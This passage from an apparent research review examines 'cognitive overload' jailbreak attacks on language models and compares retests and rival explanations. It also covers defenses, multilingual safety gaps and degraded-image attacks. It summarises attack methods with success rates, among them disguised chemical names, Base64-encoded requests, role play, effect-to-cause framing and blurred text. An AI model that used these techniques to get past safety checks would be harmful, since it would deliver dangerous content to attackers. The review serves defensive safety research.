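Attackers then found they could get the model to disguise its replies, for example by using innocent-sounding names for chemicals. A classifier that sees only the reply can miss this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore had one classifier read the reply together with the prompt. To save money, their final system screens every exchange by checking the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger check. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic and cost about a fortieth as much as their first version of the combined classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that extracted fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

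These low refusal rates are not comparable with the XSTest figures, because ordinary users rarely ask about anything close to a forbidden topic. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while most of AdvBench concerns other harms. A filter covering all of AdvBench's topics would have to classify many more borderline requests and would probably refuse more harmless ones.

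### Which defenses suit the overload prompts

None of these later studies tested Xu's prompts, so we must partly infer how well their defenses would work against them. A classifier trained on translations, like the one from Sharma and colleagues, is the most promising defense against requests in other languages, but neither Anthropic paper reports results by language. Luo and Han tried translated prompts only on undefended models, and Yin and colleagues did not test them. Any filter that screens prompts must also work in the prompt's language, and a small guard model could be worse at Kannada than the model it protects.

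DoubtProbe's reconstruction is unlikely to help with veiled expression. A softened request is short and coherent, so the system can rebuild it perfectly and find nothing missing. Yin and colleagues saw this weakness with fluent role-play prompts, where reconstruction alone lowered ASR only from 42.8% to 42.3%. The full system lowered it to 24.9%, so much of the reduction came from the check on meaning. Classifying the reply should help more, because detailed instructions for a crime are recognizable even if the request was vague. If the reply is veiled too, the classifier needs both the request and the reply.

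Effect-to-cause prompts are also fluent, but they have a form that a detector could learn to recognize. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, asked GPT-5 to spot jailbreak attempts in 91 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which the attack had worked. It caught 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when they gave it a list of known techniques. They did not measure how often it flagged innocent users, which is a real risk here because lawyers and novelists also ask about acquittals. Checking the reply avoids some of these false alarms, because the check can let through a list of ordinary legal defenses and block an answer that explains how to commit the crime.

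## Later tests and the dispute over the explanation

Two later papers retested overload prompts and got nearly opposite results, mainly because their methods for choosing prompts and counting successes differed so much. Neither tested whether overload is why the prompts work.

### Two retests

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, built a large set of jailbreaks for testing models that accept images as well as text. Chaowei Xiao coauthored both this paper and *Cognitive Overload*. The team used several known attacks, including cognitive overload, to turn 2,000 harmful requests into 89,940 jailbreak prompts. They tried every prompt on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. The overload prompts used veiled expression and effect-to-cause reasoning. The team left out multilingual overload because it depends on a model's ability in other languages.

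A second model, Llama Guard, judged whether each reply was harmful. The ASR of the overload prompts ranged from 24.3% on Qwen1.5-7B to 94.6% on Vicuna-7b. Both models had been used to select the prompts, so the rates on three models that had not are a fairer test. These were 48.6% on InternLM2-7b, 63.5% on Vicuna-13b and 70.3% on Zephyr. Because the prompts had all worked on another model already, these rates show that a successful overload prompt often works on other models too, but not how often a new one would succeed. The sample was also small, since all the percentages fit a total of 74 overload prompts.

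Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, compared their new attack with eight older ones on 30 models. They took their requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. A GPT model scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The overload prompts had an average ASR of 6.3%, the lowest of all the attacks and lower than the 7.7% for making the harmful request directly.

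The table shows how far the results differ for two models that all three teams tested.

| Study | What counted as a success | Vicuna-7b, ASR (%) | Llama-2-7b, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, sensitive word replaced | No refusal phrase | 38.1 | 21.0 |
| Xu and colleagues, effect-to-cause | No refusal phrase | 50.2 | 5.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, preselected prompts | Reply judged harmful | 94.6 | 54.1 |
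| Yang and colleagues | Top harmfulness score | 3.8 | 0.0 |

The 6.3% average understates how effective the overload prompts were. Six open models, two each from the Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families, often complied with plain requests but did so far less with overload prompts. On the other 24 models, the average rose from 2.7% for plain requests to 6.8% for overload prompts. The December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 rose from 6.3% to 21.3%, and Qwen-plus from 1.0% to 25.0%. Across all 30 models, the overload prompts did better than plain requests on 15, equally well on two and worse on 13.

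The stricter judge probably explains part of the gap with the 2023 results. A list of ordinary legal defenses contains no refusal phrase, but it shouldn't get the top score for harmfulness. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, though, because Vicuna-7b had an ASR of 24.3% on plain requests under the same judge, compared with 3.1% in 2023. Different requests or different sampling may account for that increase. Yang and colleagues let the models vary their replies and list a best-of-three setting, whereas Xu's team always took the most likely text. Newer models with better safety training could lower the average, but they can't explain the results for Vicuna.

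How Yang and colleagues implemented the attack may matter most. Their appendix describes the method as a mix of multilingual confusion, obfuscation and causal inversion, but doesn't specify which they ran. In the conference version, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 paper as an example of attacks through low-resource languages, which suggests they ran the multilingual prompts. A model like Vicuna might well answer such a prompt too poorly to get the top score.

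The comparison with plain requests may also be uneven. Nearly all the overload rates are consistent with a total of 80 requests, while Vicuna's rates for plain requests are consistent with 400, the size of the full HarmBench set. If the researchers used different sets, some of the difference in rates comes from the requests themselves. With 80 requests, one reply changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so several of the 15 wins depend on one or two replies.

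Mistral-7B complied with 46.3% of plain requests but only 1.3% of the overload prompts. The overload prompts probably changed what the model was answering or made its answers worse. They are unlikely to have made such a permissive model more careful just by being harder. A search for refusal phrases, as used in 2023, would miss such an effect.

### The rival explanation

Four months before *Cognitive Overload*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had proposed two other reasons why safety training fails, in *Jailbroken*. (This is Alexander Wei, not the Wei whose group introduced in-context defense.) One, which they called mismatched generalization, is that a model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training contains, so it can understand and answer some kinds of prompts that it never learned to refuse. The other, competing objectives, is that developers also train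 a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict with refusing.

Neither reason involves a shortage of capacity. *Jailbroken* also lists translation and replacing sensitive words with synonyms as examples of mismatched generalization, so it had already covered the basic idea behind two of Xu's three kinds of prompts.

Alexander Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and labeled the replies by hand. One of their comparisons comes closer to controlling for load than anything in *Cognitive Overload*. GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests when the prompt listed rules that discouraged the usual wording of a refusal. When the researchers reversed the rules, for instance by inviting the model to consider apologizing, it complied with none. The two prompts should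 be about equally demanding, so the meaning of the rules explains the difference in compliance.

Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request in role-play attacks, the best of which worked on GPT-4 75% of the time. The researchers saw evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. If so, training can stop one form of attack without making the prompts easier to process. Any such training was crude, though, because Claude also refused a harmless request in the same form, and other attacks still worked on it.

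The results for encoded requests are harder to interpret. When the researchers wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of representing data as text, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% and gave unclear replies to 91%, apparently because it could not read the encoding. If overload simply weakened safety, we would expect the less capable model to be easier to jailbreak. A defender of the overload account could reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo was too overloaded to answer, whereas GPT-4 had enough capacity to answer but not to check for harm. This is possible, but then more load can either raise or lower the attack success rate, and the account can't predict which without a separate measure of load.

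The rival account has a similar weakness. After any successful jailbreak, one can say that safety training did not cover that case. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, and Wei's team acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. They also classed one attack as mismatched generalization, though it fits the overload explanation at least as well. The attack presents many unrelated requests in a row, and it worked 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude.

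Later researchers have mostly kept Wei's two categories, with some caution. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide evidence for mismatched generalization. But combining techniques also makes a prompt more demanding, so this result does not count against overload.

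### Applying both accounts to the 2023 results

Mismatched generalization explains the language-switching experiments more simply than cognitive overload does, because it needs no assumption about how hard each turn is to process. If safety training covers English requests best, a model should refuse a harmful English request whatever the language of the first turn, as models such as Vicuna and ChatGPT usually did.

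Mismatched generalization also explains the results for reworded requests better than overload does. If safety training taught a model to react to certain words, as Xu and colleagues suspected, replacing those words should help an attack much more than paraphrasing does, and for most models it did. Overload would explain this difference only if a request with a replaced word were much harder to process than a paraphrase, which nobody measured.

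The 2023 paper adopts part of the rival account when it calls effect-to-cause reasoning a competing objective. But competition alone could produce the result, if the model learned to follow the instruction more strongly than it learned to refuse. The overload explanation adds a step between the conflict and the harmful answer, and the experiment does not test for that step.

None of the 2023 experiments varied load alone. One way to separate the accounts would be to train a model on a modest number of refusals in Kannada and then test it on new harmful requests in that language. The training would add coverage without making the requests shorter or simpler. If the model refused reliably, and its ability in Kannada had not changed, lack of coverage would be the better explanation. Another test would add harmless work to the prompt while keeping the language and wording familiar. If refusals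 fell steadily as the work increased, and performance on harmless tasks also fell, the results would favor overload.

### Later evidence for overload

*Cognitive Overload Attack* (Upadhayay, 2024) applied cognitive load theory more directly. It reported that overload affects language models much as it affects people, and that attackers could use it to jailbreak several leading models of the time.

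Song, Han and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, although they do not cite Xu's paper. They studied models that read text from images, an approach some developers use to fit long documents into less input. They turned 770 harmful requests, each already wrapped in a role-play jailbreak, into images at nine resolutions, so the wording stayed the same and only the legibility changed. Three language models judged the replies, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where the three disagreed.

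At the lowest resolutions the attacks failed because the models could not read the requests. The attack success rate (ASR) was also fairly low at high resolutions. It peaked in between, where the text was blurry but the models could still read most of it. The table compares each model's ASR, in percent, on ordinary text and at its most vulnerable resolution.

| Model | ASR, ordinary text | ASR, degraded image | Characters read correctly |
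|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 32.5 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 67.4 | 96.5 |

Song and colleagues attribute the peak to cognitive overload, arguing that deciphering the text takes attention away from checking whether it is harmful. The models could still read and answer the request, so this is the selective failure that Xu's argument relies on. But the effect depended heavily on the role-play wording. Without it, the attack success rate for Qwen3-VL was 11.7% with degraded images, 3.1% with sharp images and zero with ordinary text.

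The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect harmful text from the activity in each of a model's layers, the successive stages of its processing, and then applied them to the images. The classifiers detected harm in sharp images in the early layers but in degraded images only in the later ones. Song and colleagues conclude that reading the degraded images left the early layers too little capacity to recognize harm. However, they had trained the classifiers only on ordinary text, and a classifier may work less well on the unfamiliar activity that a blurry image produces, which would be a small-scale case of mismatched generalization.

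Another test makes it harder to say which resource runs out. A low-resolution image gives the model less input, and therefore less computation. The researchers added blank space until the degraded images were as large as the sharp ones, which gave Qwen3-VL about eight times as much input. Its ASR stayed high, at 69.4%. The team concluded that the difficulty of reading the text mattered, not the amount of computation. Yet they also describe safety as a problem of how the model allocates computational resources. Both could be true if the model can't use the extra computation for its safety check, but the experiment does not show this.

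Their defense is a prompt that tells the model to transcribe the text in the image, then judge whether it is harmful, and refuse if it is. It cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from 67.4% to 4%. On 300 harmless document questions, it caused no refusals and improved the answers, although it roughly doubled the output length. The overload account explains this well, because the model no longer has to read and judge at the same time.

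The rival account can explain it too. Transcription turns a blurry image into ordinary text, and Song and colleagues say that safety training is most reliable on text. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for harm and refuse. Wang and colleagues found with text prompts that such an instruction can reduce jailbreaks without transcription. The researchers could have separated these effects by testing one prompt with only a transcription step before the answer and another with only a safety check.

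If models fail to refuse because they lack room to think, a model that reasons at length before answering should refuse more often. Yang and colleagues found mixed results. With the overload prompts, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, had an ASR of 7.5%, compared with 21.3% and 15.0% for two versions of V3. But with an attack that hides the request inside nested stories, R1's ASR was 33.8%, compared with 3.8% and 0% for the V3 versions. Perhaps R1 was better at following the stories. The models also differ in training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they suggest that extra reasoning can help a model carry out a harmful task as well as recognize one.

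### Safety in other languages

The warning in *Cognitive Overload* that safety training works less well outside English has held up better than the paper's explanation for it. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, cite many later studies that found weaker safety in languages other than English. They also note that training a model to produce less toxic or biased text often carries over between languages, but training it to refuse does not carry over well.

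The survey reprints results from an earlier test of several models in ten languages. These results help assess Xu's idea that word order matters. Higher scores in the table mean less harmful replies.

| Model | English | Mandarin | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 91.9 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 62.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 89.4 | 60.2 | 36.8 | 18.4 |

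Japanese, Hindi and Bengali all normally put the verb at the end of the sentence, yet Vicuna's scores in them range from 60.2 to 18.4. The amount of available text fits these scores better than word order does, since far more text exists in Japanese than in Bengali. But PaLM 2's lowest score is in Japanese, so the amount of text is not a complete explanation. Each developer's choice of training data probably matters too.

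The survey describes a study in which models responded safely to harmful requests written in standard Arabic script, but not to those written in the Latin letters and numbers that many Arabic speakers type online. Changing the script doesn't change the word order, so distance from English word order can't explain the failure. The unfamiliar spelling could have fallen outside the safety training or made the requests harder for the models to read.

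Researchers have been slow to study these weaknesses. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops held from 2020 to 2024, and set aside the 28% that were not about the safety of language models. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese was the second most studied language, with about a tenth as many papers as English. About half of the English-only papers never mentioned which language they studied.

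Developers also disclosed little about multilingual safety. The survey looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of them supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described both safety training and red teaming in several languages. Even that work can miss languages a model is later used in. Meta's report on Llama 3 gave red-teaming results for eight languages, and other developers then adapted the model for languages outside that list, such as Indonesian. Yong and colleagues recommend publishing a model's worst score in any language alongside its average. Vicuna, for example, averaged 69.3 over the ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.
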